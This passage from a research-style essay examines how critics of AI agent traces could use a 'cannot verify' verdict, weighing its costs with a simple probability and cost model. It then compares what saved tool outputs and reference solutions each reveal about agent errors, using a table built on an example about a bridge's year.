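When the log omits a step's output, the page has changed and no copy exists, a critic could mark the step "cannot verify". Saying nothing would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the critic checked the step or that it had no way to. The critic in Li and colleagues abstains when it finds nothing wrong, so its silence doesn't show whether it could check the step. The verifier in Cui and colleagues comes closer to a "cannot verify" verdict by rating its confidence as low, medium or high, but it must still choose success or failure. The researchers use the rating to pick the best of several runs, not to withhold a verdict.

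A third verdict weakens the limit that applies when a sound trace and a faulty one look identical to the critic. Suppose it flags an error in such a trace with probability p, clears it with probability q and leaves it undecided with probability u. Then

p + q = 1 − u

The critic reports an error in the sound trace with probability p and clears the faulty trace with probability q. If it can't answer "cannot verify", u is 0 and the earlier limit applies in full. A critic that always answers "cannot verify" makes neither mistake but leaves both traces for someone else to check.

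The downside of letting the critic leave steps undecided depends on which steps it chooses. In the earlier illustration, a critic reported 24 errors in 100 steps, of which 6 were real. Suppose it now marks 15 of the 18 false findings and 2 of the 6 real ones as unverified. It then reports 7 errors, 4 of them real, so the share of real findings rises from 25% to 57%. However, the two real errors it no longer reports will be missed unless someone checks the 17 unverified steps.

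Whether this is worthwhile depends on the relative costs. Let F be the cost of a false finding, M the cost of a missed error and U the cost of leaving a step undecided. If the step is wrong with probability π, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − π)F and clearing it has an expected cost of πM. Leaving it undecided can be the cheapest choice only if

U < FM / (F + M)

When a false finding and a missed error are equally harmful, U must be less than half the harm of either. A quick look at a saved page might meet that condition, but an hour of fresh research for every unverified step probably wouldn't.

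When Zhu and Pu tested a similar verdict, the stricter instruction reduced unsupported blame but also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more cases that it could have settled. Their traces all came from faulty runs, so the test couldn't measure how many false findings the option would prevent on correct runs.

The usual measures do little to reward this kind of answer, because a critic that declines to guess gets no credit on ProcessBench or Who&When. To compare critics fairly, researchers would have to report false findings, missed errors and steps the critic left undecided separately.

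### What tool outputs and reference solutions can each establish

A saved tool output records what the agent saw, while a reference solution gives the value that was correct when someone wrote the solution. The table applies both to the bridge example, assuming the critic reads them correctly.

| What happened | With the tool outputs | With the reference solution | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread 1964 as 1946 | The value contradicts the table | The value is wrong | The agent misread a correct source |
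| The agent guessed 1931 after a failed search | The value has no source | The value matches | The agent guessed correctly |
| The agent copied 1929 from a mistaken article | The value has a source | The value is wrong | The agent trusted a bad source |
| The agent found the year through the hospital | Each claim has a source | The year matches, but the hospital claim isn't covered | The route is valid |
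| The census office changed 1964 to 1962 before the search | The value has a source | The value looks wrong | The source and the reference conflict |

A critic needs both the tool outputs and the reference to diagnose the error caused by the mistaken article. From the outputs alone, the agent appears to have made no mistake, because it reported its source accurately. With the reference alone, the critic can see that 1929 is wrong but can't tell whether the agent invented it, misread it or copied it. A developer might have the agent compare several sources if it copied the error, or improve how it reads pages if it misread one.

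When the census table has changed, the critic can't tell which value is right, even with both the evidence and the reference. It can only report the conflict, which is still better than blaming the agent for a correct reading, and someone then has to find out whether the reference is out of date.

A reference can also help when the evidence is complete but the critic doesn't know what to look for. In one *AJ-Bench* task, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code. The bug was a layer with the wrong dimensions, but the agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file, mostly examined the agent's change, and never checked that layer. A reference solution containing the correct line would have directed the judge to the layer.

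A reference solution only has to be prepared once per task and can then be used for every run of that task, while a critic with tools has to investigate each run again. If four agents each answer GAIA's 165 validation questions once, they produce 660 runs, so 165 references could replace many repeated searches. For a question that one user asks once, saving the tool outputs during the run is probably the most efficient way to give a critic the evidence.
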